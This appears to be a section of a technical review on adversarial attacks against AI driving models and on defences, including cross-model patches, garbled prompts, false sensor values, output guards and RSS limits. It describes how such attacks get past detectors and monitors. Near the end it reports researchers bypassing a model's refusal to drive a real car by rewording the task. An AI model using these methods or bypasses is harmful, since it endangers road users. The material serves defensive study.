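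In a companion paper, *Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues (2025) studied attacks in which the attacker does not know which model a car uses. They designed a patch for each of the same three models and tried it on the other two, with five runs per scene. The table gives the crossing results from both papers as percentages of frames.

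| Model under attack | Unsafe advice, 2026 paper | Unsafe advice, 2025 paper, patch made for this model | Unsafe advice, 2025 paper, patches made for the other two | Pedestrian mentioned, without and with patch, 2026 paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolphins | 73.1 | 76.0 | 61.7 and 65.2 | 92.3 and 21.2 |
| OmniDrive | 71.8 | 84.4 | 58.3 and 72.1 | 89.7 and 34.8 |
| LeapVAD | 68.4 | 71.7 | 62.1 and 68.5 | 94.6 and 48.2 |

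For OmniDrive, the two papers differ by more than 12 points in the same scene, so small differences between models are not very reliable. The broad result is more stable, with patches succeeding over both scenes in 58% to 74% of frames on models they were not made for.

The 2025 paper also reports transfer as a ratio, which is a patch's success rate on the new model divided by its success rate on the model it was made for. The published ratios run from 0.73 to 0.92, but not all of them match this definition. For LeapVAD's patch on OmniDrive at the crossing, the ratio should be 72.1 / 71.7 = 1.01, but the paper gives 0.85. The success rates are therefore safer to use than the ratios.

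In the 2026 tests, the unsafe advice also continued for 6.2 to 7.8 successive frames on average, or more than three seconds. A filter that waits for the same advice in three to five successive frames would therefore accept the wrong answer. The attack worked best between about 10 and 25 metres, where the car has to decide. Stopping from 30 km/h at 7 m/s² takes about 5 metres, and a half-second delay adds another 4, so a model that recovers only in the last few metres does so too late for the car to stop.

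LeapVAD still mentioned the pedestrian in 48.2% of frames and gave unsafe advice in 68.4%. These rates add up to 116.6%, so the model did both in at least 16.6% of frames. The true overlap could be smaller, because the mention rate comes from a keyword search that would also count a sentence saying no pedestrian is present. Still, the result resembles GPT-4o's behaviour with the robot, where recognising an obstacle did not lead to a safe recommendation.

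Fernandez and colleagues tried combining the answers of several different models as a defence, but the attack still succeeded in 58% to 64% of cases. One reason is that the models share weaknesses. Another is that voting helps only when each model is usually right. If three models each fail 65% of the time, independently, a majority of them fails 72% of the time. Under the same assumption, a rule that brakes whenever any model recommends it would fail in 27% of cases, but it would cause more needless stops.

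The evidence on patches has limits. The success rate counts unsafe recommendations, not collisions. All three models used a single forward camera. A car with radar or lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, would also have information that the patch does not alter. Fernandez and colleagues leave tests with physical displays on a closed course to future work.

An attacker can also alter the video the model receives. *Transferable Spatial Temporal Coherence Adversarial Attack on Black-Box Vision Language Models* (Bin Jahlan, Alhothali and Alhothali, 2026) describes changes to driving videos that a viewer should not notice, and reports success rates of 71% to 96.5% on two general-purpose models and about 47% on Dolphins. The paper measures success by how few words the model's new description shares with the old one, which does not show that a car would drive differently. The attacker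 must change the digital video, so the first defence is to protect the camera connection inside the car, though this does not protect against a poster.

### Whether the reasoning and the path fail together

A person or a runtime monitor could use a driving model's written reasoning as a warning if the reasoning went wrong whenever the model's path did. In *ReasonBreak*, Teymoorianfard, Petit and colleagues (2026) tested this on Alpamayo 1 and 1.5, two released versions of NVIDIA's driving model. They left the camera images unchanged and garbled the model's text input, for example with spelling errors that preserved its meaning. The attacker can alter this text and observe the outputs, but cannot see inside the model.

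The open-loop tests used recorded scenes, so the model's path did not affect what came next. The attacker could try up to 100 garbled versions of the text for each of 195 scenes. For Alpamayo 1, at least one version changed the meaning of the reasoning in 76% to 89% of scenes, depending on which part of the reasoning the attacker targeted. The path became at least one metre worse in only 34% of scenes. For Alpamayo 1.5, which had additional reinforcement learning, the figures were 42% to 63% for reasoning and 11.5% for the path.

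The closed-loop tests used 50 simulated clips, with one random corruption at each step and no searching. The path attack succeeded in 72% of clips for Alpamayo 1 and 48% for Alpamayo 1.5. These rates are higher than the open-loop ones, possibly because small errors build up when each path changes what the camera sees next. The success criteria also differ. In closed loop, a clip counts as a success if the car strays far enough from its reference for long enough, after subtracting the deviation in a run with clean text. The subtraction removes drift common to both runs but leaves chance differences between them. With 50 clips, the 95% interval around the 72% rate is about 58% to 83%.

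Teymoorianfard and colleagues found only a weak correlation between changes in the model's written reasoning and changes in its path. Sometimes the reasoning changed a great deal but the path hardly moved, and sometimes the path went badly wrong while the reasoning stayed nearly the same. A monitor that relied on the reasoning would miss dangerous paths and raise alarms over harmless rewording.

A high attack success rate does not translate directly into crashes. Successful attacks on Alpamayo 1 added about three or four collisions across the 50 clips. Alpamayo 1.5 resisted more attacks, but in the open-loop tests, successful attacks on its reasoning more consistently made driving less safe, for instance by shortening the time to collision.

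Garbled text can also slow a model down. In 25% of the open-loop scenes for Alpamayo 1, the attacker at least doubled the length of the reasoning, and processing time rises in proportion to that length. Doubling the 70 milliseconds that Alpamayo-R1 spent on reasoning would bring its total time to about 169 milliseconds, and a car at 50 km/h would travel almost a metre during the extra 70 milliseconds.

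It is less clear how an attacker would reach this text in a real car. The main tests garbled the system prompt and the user prompt. In a finished car, the system prompt would normally be a fixed string, and the software could compare it with a protected copy before every use. Navigation commands change from trip to trip, so an attacker could more plausibly tamper with them. Garbling only these commands worsened Alpamayo 1.5's path in 12% of open-loop scenes, about the same as garbling the main prompt.

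Teymoorianfard and colleagues also tried a simple filter that converts text to lower case, strips unusual characters and corrects each word against a small vocabulary. On Alpamayo 1, it cut the success rate of attacks that aim to change the model's overall reasoning from 84% to 43% and added almost no delay. The filter is a sensible first measure for text from speech recognition or navigation, but it has no effect on camera images.

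### False data about other vehicles

Some research systems predict other drivers' movements by giving a language model measurements written as text. Wang and Liu (2025), in *Robustness of LLM-enabled vehicle trajectory prediction under data security threats*, trained versions of Llama 2 on highD, a set of drone recordings of German motorways. The prompt gives a vehicle's recent positions and the speeds and distances of its neighbours in up to eight directions. The model predicts the vehicle's positions over the next four seconds and whether it will keep its lane, move left or move right.

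The attacker changes one value for one neighbouring vehicle by up to 10%. Wang and Liu suggest that an attacker could do this by manipulating a sensor or forging a V2X message. In the experiment, they changed the number directly in the prompt, without changing how any other car drove. As in the other studies, the attacker sees the model's answers but not its internals.

The table shows results on 1,000 test scenes. Position error is the typical distance, in metres, between predicted and actual positions after four seconds. The F1 score runs from 0 to 100 and accounts for both missed and falsely predicted manoeuvres.

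| Model | Position error, clean | Position error, attacked | F1, clean | F1, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 billion parameters | 0.70 | 0.90 | 92 | 81 |
| Same model, shorter training | 0.71 | 0.75 | 90 | 84 |
| 7 billion parameters | 0.88 | 0.89 | 87 | 80 |
| 13 billion, with step-by-step reasoning | 0.69 | 0.77 | 95 | 88 |

The main model's position error rose by 29%, but that is only 20 centimetres in a lane more than three metres wide. The fall in the F1 score seems more serious, because a planner may brake or hold its course depending on whether the model predicts that another car will move over. Wang and Liu did not connect the predictor to a planner, so the effect on driving is unknown.

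The larger model was more accurate on clean data, but under attack it did no better than the smaller one. Longer training raised the clean F1 score from 90 to 92 but lowered the score under attack from 84 to 81. Wang and Liu suggest that the more specialised model relied too heavily on exact values. If so, choosing a model by its clean accuracy could favour one that is more vulnerable to attack.

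Random changes of the same size had no clear effect. To do harm, the attacker has to know the current scene, find the right value to change and deliver the false number before the scene changes. Wang and Liu say the search takes a lot of computation. Their results therefore show how sensitive the model is, but give less evidence of how easily someone could exploit that sensitivity on a motorway.

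The natural defence is to check values against each other. Suppose a car ahead travels at 30 m/s and the attacker raises its reported speed by 10%. After one second, the car will be 3 metres from where the reported speed predicts, which tracking software should detect. Sideways movement is harder to check, because a 10% error in the speed of a car changing lanes at 1 m/s produces a discrepancy of only 10 centimetres after a second, which may be within ordinary measurement noise. Wang and Liu propose extra checks on the values their attack exploited most often, including the speeds of vehicles ahead and the distance to the vehicle behind.

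Step-by-step reasoning also helped. With it, the model still lost 7 points of F1 under attack, but ended at 88 instead of 81. Wang and Liu think the reasoning spreads the decision over more inputs, so one false number matters less. However, the reasoning takes more computing, which is a drawback when a prediction must be ready several times a second.

### Keeping instructions apart from data

Developers can mark which part of the input contains instructions and train the model to treat everything else as evidence. This is worth doing, but it only strengthens the learned separation described earlier and does not guarantee it.

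Teymoorianfard and colleagues gave the driving model Alpamayo 1 clean, correctly spelled malicious instructions. The model largely ignored them, and its paths were no worse than with a neutral prompt. The instructions were typed, however, and the model may respond differently to words on a wall.

A stricter design uses two components. The first processes the camera images and can only fill in a form with fixed options, such as whether a crossing is occupied, empty or unclear. The second receives the form and the authorised instructions, but not the images, and chooses an action. An attacker's sentence cannot reach the second component because the form has no field for it.

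This would help when a model detects the danger but a sign overrides it, as happened with GPT-4o in the robot test. The form would record an obstacle, and the sign's text would not be passed on. It would help much less against the patches that removed pedestrians from the model's description, because the first component would then mark the crossing as empty. A sign could also cause the first component to fill in the form incorrectly.

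The form also discards anything its designers did not anticipate, which weakens the case for using a language model in rare situations. It may have no option for a police officer waving traffic onto the pavement. Designers can add an "other" field that makes the car slow down, but an attacker can then try to trigger that response.

Requiring a digital signature is another way to separate trusted instructions from untrusted text. Burbano and colleagues point out that this suits places with a known set of trusted people, such as a household. But a car on a public road has to respond to strangers, including a road worker holding a handwritten sign.

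### Reading only recognised signs

Road authorities use a limited set of official signs, so a conventional classifier can identify them and pass their type and position to the planner. The software can cover other text, such as a command on a poster, before the image reaches the VLM. This should block many attacks like those in the CHAI experiments, but Burbano and colleagues discuss text filtering without testing it, so its success rate on driving scenes is unknown.

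An attacker can still put up a convincing copy of an official sign. The filter also has to find text at a distance, at an angle and in any language. It may cover something the car needs, such as a temporary sign at roadworks. Burbano and colleagues similarly object to removing all text, because automated cars already struggle with workers who direct traffic by hand or with signs.

A reasonable compromise is to let unrecognised text make the car more cautious but never less. A handwritten "road closed" sign could make it slow down and look for confirmation, while a handwritten sign giving permission to proceed would have no effect. The example car would still need the proposed limits on braking and stopping, because without them a cheap sign could block a road.

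### Agreement among sensors and maps

A printed pattern changes what a camera records, but a lidar or radar still detects a person standing on the crossing. A map adds information that no roadside sign can alter. It can show that there is no road to the left, but not whether a pedestrian is on the crossing, and it may be out of date at roadworks.

The benefit of using several sensors depends on what the car does when they disagree. Suppose an attacker can fool the camera model 70% of the time and the lidar 5% of the time, independently. If the car stops when either one reports a pedestrian, it fails to stop only when both miss the person, which happens in 3.5% of cases. But an attacker who wants to cause a needless stop only has to fool one of them, which works in 71.5% of cases. If the car stops only when both report a pedestrian, the attacker can prevent a necessary stop in 71.5% of cases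 and cause a needless one in 3.5%.

For a crossing, the first rule is clearly better, because a needless stop in a city usually does less harm than hitting someone. The balance is different on a motorway, where sudden braking can cause a serious crash, so designers have to choose the rule for each situation. Slowing gently while collecting more measurements is often a useful compromise.

The 5% figure is only an illustration, since lidar also has weaknesses. Burbano and colleagues cite attacks that insert false points into its measurements. Sensors also lose their independence if one jointly trained network combines their data, because a pattern in the camera image might then affect how the network interprets the lidar data. A separate detector that never receives the camera image avoids this problem.

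### Adversarial training and input purification

In adversarial training, developers create attacked inputs, label them with the correct answers and train the model on them. The standard form of the goal is

min over *θ* of the average of [ max over *δ* in *D* of *L*(*f*θ(*x* + *δ*), *y*) ]

Here *x* is an image, *y* the correct answer, *f*θ the model with adjustable numbers *θ*, and *L* its error. The inner part finds the most damaging change *δ* in a permitted set *D*, and the outer part adjusts the model to reduce the resulting error. The search has to continue throughout training, because each update can create new weaknesses.

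This means the method requires a lot of computation for large models. *NutVLM* (Peng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) calls it impractical for large VLMs for this reason and because it reduces accuracy on ordinary images. Developers must also choose *D* in advance, and a model that has learned to withstand small changes in pixel values may still obey a large, clear sign. Burbano and colleagues left adversarial training to future work.

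NutVLM is designed to clean the input without changing the driving model. Its detector, NutNet++, reconstructs each image block by block. The reconstruction should be poor where the image looks unlike normal driving scenes. The detector then measures the size and distribution of the reconstruction errors.

If *e*b is the share of the total error in block *b*, the spread is the entropy *H* = −Σ *e*b log *e*b. Scaled to lie between 0 and 1, it reaches 1 when every block has the same error and 0 when a single block has all of it. The detector also calculates *C*, the share of the error in the most heavily affected connected area, and combines the two as

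*S* = *C* × (1 − *H*)^0.8

A patch that confines all the error to one block has *C* = 1 and *H* = 0, so *S* = 1. Noise spread evenly over the whole image has *H* = 1, so *S* = 0. When the detector finds an attack with a high *S*, the system covers the affected area in grey. When *S* is low, the system treats the attack as noise across the image and adds corrective words to the prompt if the image and prompt no longer match well.

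Peng and colleagues report that NutVLM improved overall scores by 4.89% on the Dolphins benchmark, which grades answers to driving questions. Average gains were 3.83% against local patches and 1.06% against noise across the whole image. On another benchmark, NutVLM reached an F1 score of 73.94%, which means it missed about one attack in four if missed attacks and false alarms were equal in number. The gains are modest, and better answers to questions do not show how many collisions NutVLM would prevent.

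NutVLM avoids retraining, and Peng and colleagues describe it as fast, but some of its steps take much more computation than others. It has to reconstruct every frame. Covering a patch then adds little work, while finding the corrective words requires an optimisation as the car is moving. Alpamayo-R1 used 99 of its 100 milliseconds without any such check, so a carmaker that added one would need faster hardware, a smaller model or a later deadline.

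False alarms are another problem. At ten frames a second, a detector that wrongly flags 1% of normal frames raises a false alarm every ten seconds on average. Even an error rate of one in 100,000 frames means a false alarm about every three hours. Covering the flagged part of an image in grey is less disruptive than stopping the car, but it might hide a pedestrian standing in front of an unusual advertisement.

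NutVLM is designed to counter noise and visually abnormal patches. A neatly printed sign with ordinary text may look much like the other signs in the scene and reconstruct well, so it could pass the detector. Purification is therefore probably a poor substitute for controls on text.

### Attackers who know the defence

Testing a defence only against older attacks can make it look much stronger than it is. Those attacks were designed for the unprotected model, so they may fail because of details that a new attacker could easily change. Keeping the defence secret is no more reliable than keeping the model secret.

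An attacker who knows about a detector can search for an input that makes the model choose the wrong action while keeping the detector's score below its alarm threshold. Black-box access is enough, because the attacker can treat the detector and the driving model as one system and observe the final answer. The defence may still slow the search or rule out the most effective patterns, and a good test measures the size of these effects.

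Few of these studies ran such a test. Burbano and colleagues proposed defences but did not evaluate them. Teymoorianfard and colleagues say that their text filter does not address adaptive attacks, in which the attacker adjusts to the defence. Peng and colleagues report gains against seven types of attack, but those gains do not show how NutVLM would perform against patterns designed to pass NutNet++.

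The transfer study comes somewhat closer to testing an adaptive attack. Fernandez and colleagues designed one patch against all three driving models together, as an attacker might if carmakers used different models as a defence. The patch succeeded in 64% to 70% of cases, so that attacker loses little by not knowing which model a car has. Wang and Liu's test of step-by-step reasoning was also adaptive in a limited sense, because they searched for the most damaging value on the model that used reasoning. However, the attacker could change only one value, and Wang and Liu leave attacks on several values to future work.

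In a fair test, the testers would have the defence's code and thresholds, and at least as many queries as the original attack used. They would report the attack's success rate with and without the defence, and the false alarms and added delay in normal driving. The 300 trials at new crossings, proposed as a requirement for the example car, could be the final stage.

Some defences do not depend on what the attacker knows. Burbano and colleagues suggest adapting provable patch defences, which guarantee the result for any patch up to a certain size. In a simple version, the software covers one region of the image at a time and asks the model for an action. The car proceeds only if every answer is "proceed". If one of the covers hides the whole patch and the model correctly answers "brake", no pattern on the patch can make the car proceed.

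The guarantee fails if the model would have made the mistake even without the patch, or if the patch is larger than the cover. A single wrong "brake" answer also stops the car, so needless stops become more common. The method also needs a lot of computation. At 29 milliseconds per answer, the fastest figure for Alpamayo-R1, checking 100 cover positions one after another takes 2.9 seconds per image, during which a car at 50 km/h travels about 40 metres.

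## Limits on what the model can make a vehicle do

Every input defence examined so far lets some attacks through or is too slow for a moving car. A careful designer therefore assumes that someone will eventually fool the model, and builds the rest of the vehicle so that a wrong answer does limited harm. The model can take only a few actions, a runtime monitor checks its output before the brakes and steering respond, and the vehicle performs a fallback manoeuvre if the output fails the check.

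### A narrow output and few privileges

The simplest limit is an interface that cannot express most dangerous commands. If a planner accepts only "yield", "proceed" and "change lane", a manipulated model can still send the wrong command, but it cannot request full throttle or a sharp turn.

A model that outputs a path has far more freedom, so designers need numerical limits on speed, braking and curvature, and an expiry time after which the vehicle stops following the path. Alpamayo-R1 plans 6.4 seconds ahead, which is about 89 metres at 50 km/h. Without an expiry time, a car could drive that whole distance on outdated information about the road after its model had stopped running.

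Least privilege is the security principle that a component gets only the access it needs for its task. Under this principle, the design should let a driving model send paths to the monitor but make it impossible for the model to send messages to the brake controller, change the monitor's thresholds, switch off emergency braking or install software. A cabin assistant needs even less access. For instance, it can suggest a destination for a passenger to confirm without any connection to the software that plans the path.

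The vehicle's electronics have to enforce these limits, because a manipulated model may ignore an instruction to stay within them. Many cars connect their controllers through a CAN bus, a shared network whose basic version does not let a controller check who sent a message. If the computer that runs the model is connected directly to this bus, an intruder on that computer can imitate other controllers. A gateway between the computer and the bus can prevent much of this by forwarding only listed message types with permitted values. The monitor should be on the vehicle's side of the gateway, on a processor that the model's software cannot write to.

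NVIDIA says that Halos OS, its operating system for automated vehicles, uses a hypervisor (software that divides one computer into isolated parts) to keep failures from reaching the vehicle controls. Even if this works as claimed, it does not protect against a roadside sign that fools the model, because the model's path still arrives through the channel that designers built for it. Another component therefore also has to check what the path would make the car do.

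### One decision cycle

*Herding End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guards* (Patiño Idarraga, Silva and colleagues, 2026) describes such a check, a guard that sits between an end-to-end driving network and the vehicle. The network plans a path and a speed, which become a steering command and a second command that runs from −1 for full braking to 1 for full throttle. The guard applies five rules, which cover obstacles on the planned path, the speed limit, red lights, pedestrians, and steering too sharply for the current speed.

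Suppose a sign causes the network to command the car to drive on while a pedestrian is on the crossing. The car is travelling at 50 km/h, or 13.9 m/s, and has 20 metres left after subtracting a safety buffer. This simplified example uses formulas from the paper and illustrative numbers.

1. The network's path translates into light throttle, *u*₀ = 0.3, and almost straight steering, *s*₀ = 0.05.
2. The guard takes the pedestrian's position and the car's speed from the scene data.
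3. The pedestrian rule calculates the highest speed from which the car can still stop, √(2*bd*). With braking *b* of 4 m/s² and distance *d* of 20 metres, this is 12.6 m/s, so the car is about 1.3 m/s too fast. The rule divides this excess by a scaling constant, here 5 m/s, and sets an upper limit of −0.25 on *u*.
4. The guard chooses the permitted command closest to the proposal by minimising ½[(*u* − *u*₀)² + (*s* − *s*₀)²]. The result is *u* = −0.25 with the steering unchanged.
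5. The car brakes, and the developers can trace the intervention to the pedestrian rule. A tenth of a second later the car is 1.4 metres closer, and the limit tightens to about −0.32.

If the proposal had satisfied all five rules, the guard would have passed it on unchanged. The four rules on speed and braking set only upper limits on *u*, so full braking always satisfies them. The guard can therefore always find a permitted command, but it cannot accelerate or swerve out of danger.

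Patiño Idarraga and colleagues tested the guard on simulated driving benchmarks with rare and unfamiliar situations. They report that it raised the success rate by 15% and cut safety-critical collisions by up to 53%, while the overall driving score stayed the same. This is evidence that a few explicit rules can improve a trained driving system without retraining it. However, even in the best result, almost half of these collisions remained, and the tests did not measure how well the guard resists an attacker.

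Choosing the closest permitted command makes sense when the driving network is usually right, but under attack it makes the car do what the attacker wants as far as the rules allow. If a guard has to correct the same kind of proposal several times in a row, it should probably switch to a fallback that does not use the model's output.

Other designs change the planned path instead of the command. *Towards Safer Autonomous Driving in an Open World* (2026) describes two of them. SafetyNet changes a network's proposed path if the car could not physically follow it or if it would break traffic rules or be likely to cause a collision. FusionAssurance calculates a new path that stays close to the network's proposal but keeps away from obstacles. The paper's own safety layer uses a conventional planner and a structured store of knowledge about the scene, rather than vision-language models, which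 may respond slowly and describe things that are not there.

A replacement for the model's output has to be ready before the car needs it. A separate planner can calculate and store a safe stopping path in every cycle. If the model's next output is late or fails the check, the controller follows the stored path. This fallback needs working brakes, steering and power, but no further output from the model.

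### Following distance and response time

The calculation at the crossing treats the hazard as if it were standing still. For a moving car ahead, many designers use Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of driving rules from the driver-assistance company Mobileye. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, accept that no car can avoid every collision, since other drivers can hit it. Their rules aim to ensure that an automated car never causes one. The minimum safe distance behind another car travelling in the same direction is

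*d* = *v*r ρ + *a*ρ²/2 + (*v*r + *a*ρ)²/(2*b*min) − *v*f²/(2*b*max)

If the result is negative, *d* is zero. The symbols are:

- *d*, the gap between the front of the rear car and the back of the front car;
- *v*r and *v*f, the speeds of the rear and front cars;
- ρ, the rear car's response time, from the moment the front car brakes until the rear car does;
- *a*, the most the rear car might accelerate during that time;
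- *b*min, the least braking the rear car then applies;
- *b*max, the hardest braking expected of the front car.

The first two terms give the distance the rear car covers before it brakes, and the third gives its braking distance. The last term subtracts the front car's braking distance, since that car also moves forward while stopping. The table uses a speed of 20 m/s (72 km/h) for both cars, *a* = 3 m/s², *b*min = 4 m/s² and *b*max = 8 m/s².

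| Response time, seconds | Safe distance, metres |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 32 |
| 0.5 | 43 |
| 1.0 | 63 |
| 2.0 | 106 |

Going from 0.5 to 1.0 seconds adds almost 20 metres, although a car at 20 m/s covers only 10 metres in the extra half second. Most of the rest comes from the worst-case assumption that the rear car is still accelerating when the front car brakes, so it has more speed to lose.

Suppose a car follows 43 metres behind another because its designers expected the model to respond in half a second, but the model takes a full second. In the formula's worst case, the car accelerates during the delay and hits the stopped car ahead at about 45 km/h. If it holds its speed instead, it hits at about 14 km/h. It would stop in time if it braked at 8 m/s², as the car ahead did, but that may not be possible on a wet road.

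Response time is the main reason to keep a slow model out of emergency braking. It includes sensing, calculation and the build-up of brake pressure, so the 160 to 190 milliseconds that NVIDIA's small in-car model needs to plan a path are only part of the total. An attacker may also be able to lengthen the delay, as the experiments with garbled text showed. Emergency braking should therefore run from the distance sensors through simple software to the brakes, on its own clock and without waiting for the model. The model can still do less urgent work, such as choosing a lane or leaving a larger gap in heavy rain.

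RSS also defines how the rear car must respond when the gap becomes too small. It may accelerate by at most *a* for the response time, and must then brake by at least *b*min until the gap is safe again. If it has already stopped, it must not start moving. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car on a single-lane road that follows these rules never hits the car ahead, provided that the car ahead does not reverse or brake harder than *b*max. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) studies the distance and the response using formal verification. A monitor can calculate the limit for each nearby car separately and apply the strictest one, which keeps the amount of computation small.

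The proof depends on its assumptions, and an attacker can violate them. For example, a heavy object thrown onto the road stops almost at once. Setting *b*max to infinity would cover this case, but the car would then have to stay 68 metres behind every vehicle instead of 43. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say this would prevent a normal flow of traffic, and they want regulators to set the values. When two cars approach each other in the same lane, the safe distance must include both braking distances. At the same speeds and with a response time of 0.5 seconds, the cars need about 136 metres if both brake at 4 m/s².

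### NVIDIA's two stacks

The Simplex design runs a simple, verified controller beside a more capable, unverified one, and the system can switch to the simple one. NVIDIA's DRIVE AV software similarly pairs a learned stack with a classical one, which NVIDIA says provides redundancy and "safety guardrails".

A diagram in a product brief from NVIDIA (2025) shows a conventional chain of perception, prediction and planning alongside an end-to-end model. In this design, the vehicle's control software receives either a validated plan from the end-to-end model or a fallback plan. The diagram also includes anomalies, uncertainty and safety guardrails, which suggests that these determine which plan is used.

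In January 2026, Huang called the arbitrating component a "policy and safety evaluator". Constellation Research lists it as a separate part of the stack. TechInformed quotes Huang as saying that when the system is not very confident, the evaluator returns control to "a simpler, safer guardrail system".

All of this is NVIDIA's own account, though the company also reports some outside assessment. According to its brief, the inspection company TÜV SÜD certified an earlier version of the operating system to ASIL D and NVIDIA's engineering processes to ISO/SAE 21434, and TÜV Rheinland assessed DRIVE AV against United Nations safety requirements for complex electronics. These are meaningful checks on how NVIDIA develops its products, but they do not show how often the evaluator accepts a dangerous path or rejects a good one.

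If an attacker is present, the model's confidence is a weak basis for choosing between it and the simpler stack. An adversarial patch can make a model confidently wrong, in which case the car would not switch. An attacker might also lower the model's confidence to force the car onto the simpler stack, which may handle fewer situations. NVIDIA's "safety guardrails" could catch the first kind of attack by checking the path itself, so the design may be stronger than Huang's short description suggests.

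It is also unclear how independent the two stacks are. A product page from NVIDIA calls the classical stack "safety-certified" and places Alpamayo on the learned one, and NVIDIA's *Robotaxi and Autonomous Vehicle Safety* pairs Alpamayo with "independent safety checks". Neither page explains what "independent" means. Separate software on separate processors would protect against many faults, but if both stacks rely on the same cameras to find pedestrians, a printed pattern might affect both. A buyer should ask how often the two stacks fail together under attack. A Level 4 car based on the same software would need much stronger evidence than the Level 2 CLA, whose driver can still take over.

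### A small open example

In *DrivingBench*, Ramabadran, Mahns and Gessler (2026) connected four general-purpose models to a 2022 Toyota Corolla and released their code and recordings. The models had to drive the car 127 metres between cones in an empty car park. Each model could view images from the front cameras, issue a motion command or stop the car. A motion command specified a direction, a steering percentage, a speed and a duration of 5 to 60 seconds, and the car could keep moving while the model worked on its next command.

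Several limits applied outside the models. A timer braked the car when a command expired, but it did not respond to obstacles. The software rejected speeds above 3.5 m/s and shut the system down if the measured speed stayed above 6 m/s for half a second. The driver-assistance software openpilot limited how fast and how far the steering wheel could turn. A person sat in the driver's seat with a foot over the brake.

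Each model had up to three attempts in one conversation. The table shows how far each model got along the course and the median time between its previous action and a new motion command.

| Model | Attempt 1 | Attempt 2 | Attempt 3 | Delay, seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49% | 100% | Not needed | 4.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9% | 10% | 45% | 22.2 |
| Grok 4.6 | 8% | 11% | 10% | 12.5 |
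| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6% | 6% | 6% | 5.4 |

The ranking is weak evidence because each model had only one conversation. The scores also depend on how far the car may drift from the centre line. Ramabadran and colleagues counted progress only while the car was within 4 metres of the line, and a 3-metre limit would lower Astra's first score from 49% to 17%.

In all ten failed attempts, the person braked because the car had left the course or was about to hit something, even though the car had executed only permitted commands. The limits kept the car slow enough for a person to intervene, but they did not keep it on the course.

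Some of the limits were also generous. The longest permitted command at the highest permitted speed would take the car 210 metres, well beyond the end of the course. A shorter expiry time would reduce this distance but cause more unwanted stops. In an earlier version of the software, repeated delays of 400 milliseconds left the controller without a valid plan in 2.7% of its control steps.

A vehicle can also exceed a limit that applies only to the model's commands. In its third attempt, GPT-5.6 Sol requested 1 m/s and the car reached 2.8 m/s, because the Toyota's speed control overshot when starting from rest. The shutdown at 6 m/s was a sensible addition because it used the measured speed. Steering limits can create risk too. The car's minimum turning radius was about 16 metres in typical conditions, which prevents a model from swerving violently but contributed to Claude Fable 5.1's failure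 at a corner in its third attempt.

Designers also have to decide what happens after a command is rejected. In DrivingBench, the previous command kept running. That was tolerable at walking pace, but on a road the car would continue with a plan that the model had just tried to change. Because each rejection delayed the model by several seconds, Ramabadran and colleagues now move most unsuitable values to the nearest permitted one instead of rejecting them. According to the models' prompt, any connected chat could also replace the active command. This is convenient in an experiment, but in a production car only one authenticated component should be able to do so.

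These models respond far too slowly for emergency driving. With Astra's median delay of 4.9 seconds as the response time, the RSS formula gives a minimum safe distance of 123 metres at 20 m/s, even if the car does not accelerate during the delay.

A model's refusals cannot replace these limits. During development, GPT-6 Astra often refused to control a real car, even after assurances about the safety driver. After Ramabadran and colleagues reworded the task and removed most of the information about the physical stakes, it drove in every attempt. They had a legitimate purpose, but an attacker could make the same changes.

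### When the monitor has the same blind spot

A monitor can block a dangerous path only if its data shows the danger. The guard from Patiño Idarraga and colleagues takes most of its data from the driving network itself, including the detected objects, an overhead map of the scene and the planned path. This saves computation and makes the guard easy to attach. But a patch that removes a pedestrian from the network's detections could also remove the pedestrian from the guard's data, and step 3 of the example would then set no limit.

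The guard is partly protected against this. Its obstacle rule also uses radar to find solid objects of any kind, and applies whichever limit is stricter. But people reflect radar more weakly than cars do, and the rule considers only objects near the network's planned path. When that path seems to go around an obstacle, the guard checks a narrower corridor so that it does not block the manoeuvre. An attacker who can bend the planned path might therefore also make the guard overlook the obstacle. Patiño Idarraga and colleagues did not test this possible weakness.

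Fernandez and colleagues found that adversarial patches made for one driving model often work on others, so adding another camera-based network helps less than expected. A monitor with its own lidar or radar, its own processor and separately developed software costs more but is less likely to fail at the same time as the driving model.

The model's reasoning is not an independent source either. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) proposes a monitor that compares a vision-language-action (VLA) model's path with its description of the intended manoeuvre. This can catch cases where the model describes a stop but its path continues. But if a sign has caused the model to proceed when it should stop, the description and the path agree, so the monitor detects no mismatch.

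### Harm within the limits

A car can obey every physical limit and still do something harmful. It can keep a safe distance and a legal speed while turning into a closed road or taking a passenger to the wrong place. *Causal Scene Narration* (2026) points out that RSS and similar methods work with distances and speeds, so they cannot detect that a model has misinterpreted a direction or hallucinated part of the scene. The paper evaluates an additional monitor that checks for inconsistent directions as the car approaches a junction.

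Checks are worth adding for mistakes that designers can describe precisely. A route check can compare the chosen road with the authorised route, and a map check can reject a turn the wrong way into a one-way street. But each check covers only one kind of mistake and depends on another source of information that could be wrong.

Limits on single commands also don't prevent harm that builds up over repeated commands. If the rules allow braking of up to 3 m/s², an attacker might trigger that braking every few seconds on a busy road without breaking a rule. The monitor should keep a short history and limit how often the model can cause the same action. If the model reaches that limit, the car can ignore the model's advice for a while and drive more simply.

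### Stops that an attacker wants

An attacker can also use the monitor itself to stop the car. The guard described above can only reduce acceleration or increase braking, so a false obstacle on the planned path may be enough. A person can similarly hold a stopped car in place by repeatedly triggering the RSS rule that it must stay still in a dangerous situation.

Gentle braking reduces the danger to the traffic behind. With the earlier values for acceleration and braking, a human driver who follows at 20 m/s and takes a second to react needs a gap of 63 metres if the car ahead brakes at 8 m/s², but 38 metres if it brakes at 4 m/s². A fallback triggered only by a suspicious output should therefore brake gently, and full braking should require a separate sensor to detect an obstacle. If that sensor misses a real hazard, gentle braking may come too late.

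Where the car stops matters as much as how hard it brakes. A stop on a quiet street is usually safe, but a stop in a tunnel can block emergency services, and one on a railway crossing can kill everyone on board. Pulling over can also be dangerous. In 2023, a Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco stopped after hitting a pedestrian, then dragged her while pulling over. Patiño Idarraga and colleagues cite the incident as a case in which one badly handled interaction halted a whole programme. The incident was not an attack, but an attacker could exploit the same kind of fixed response.

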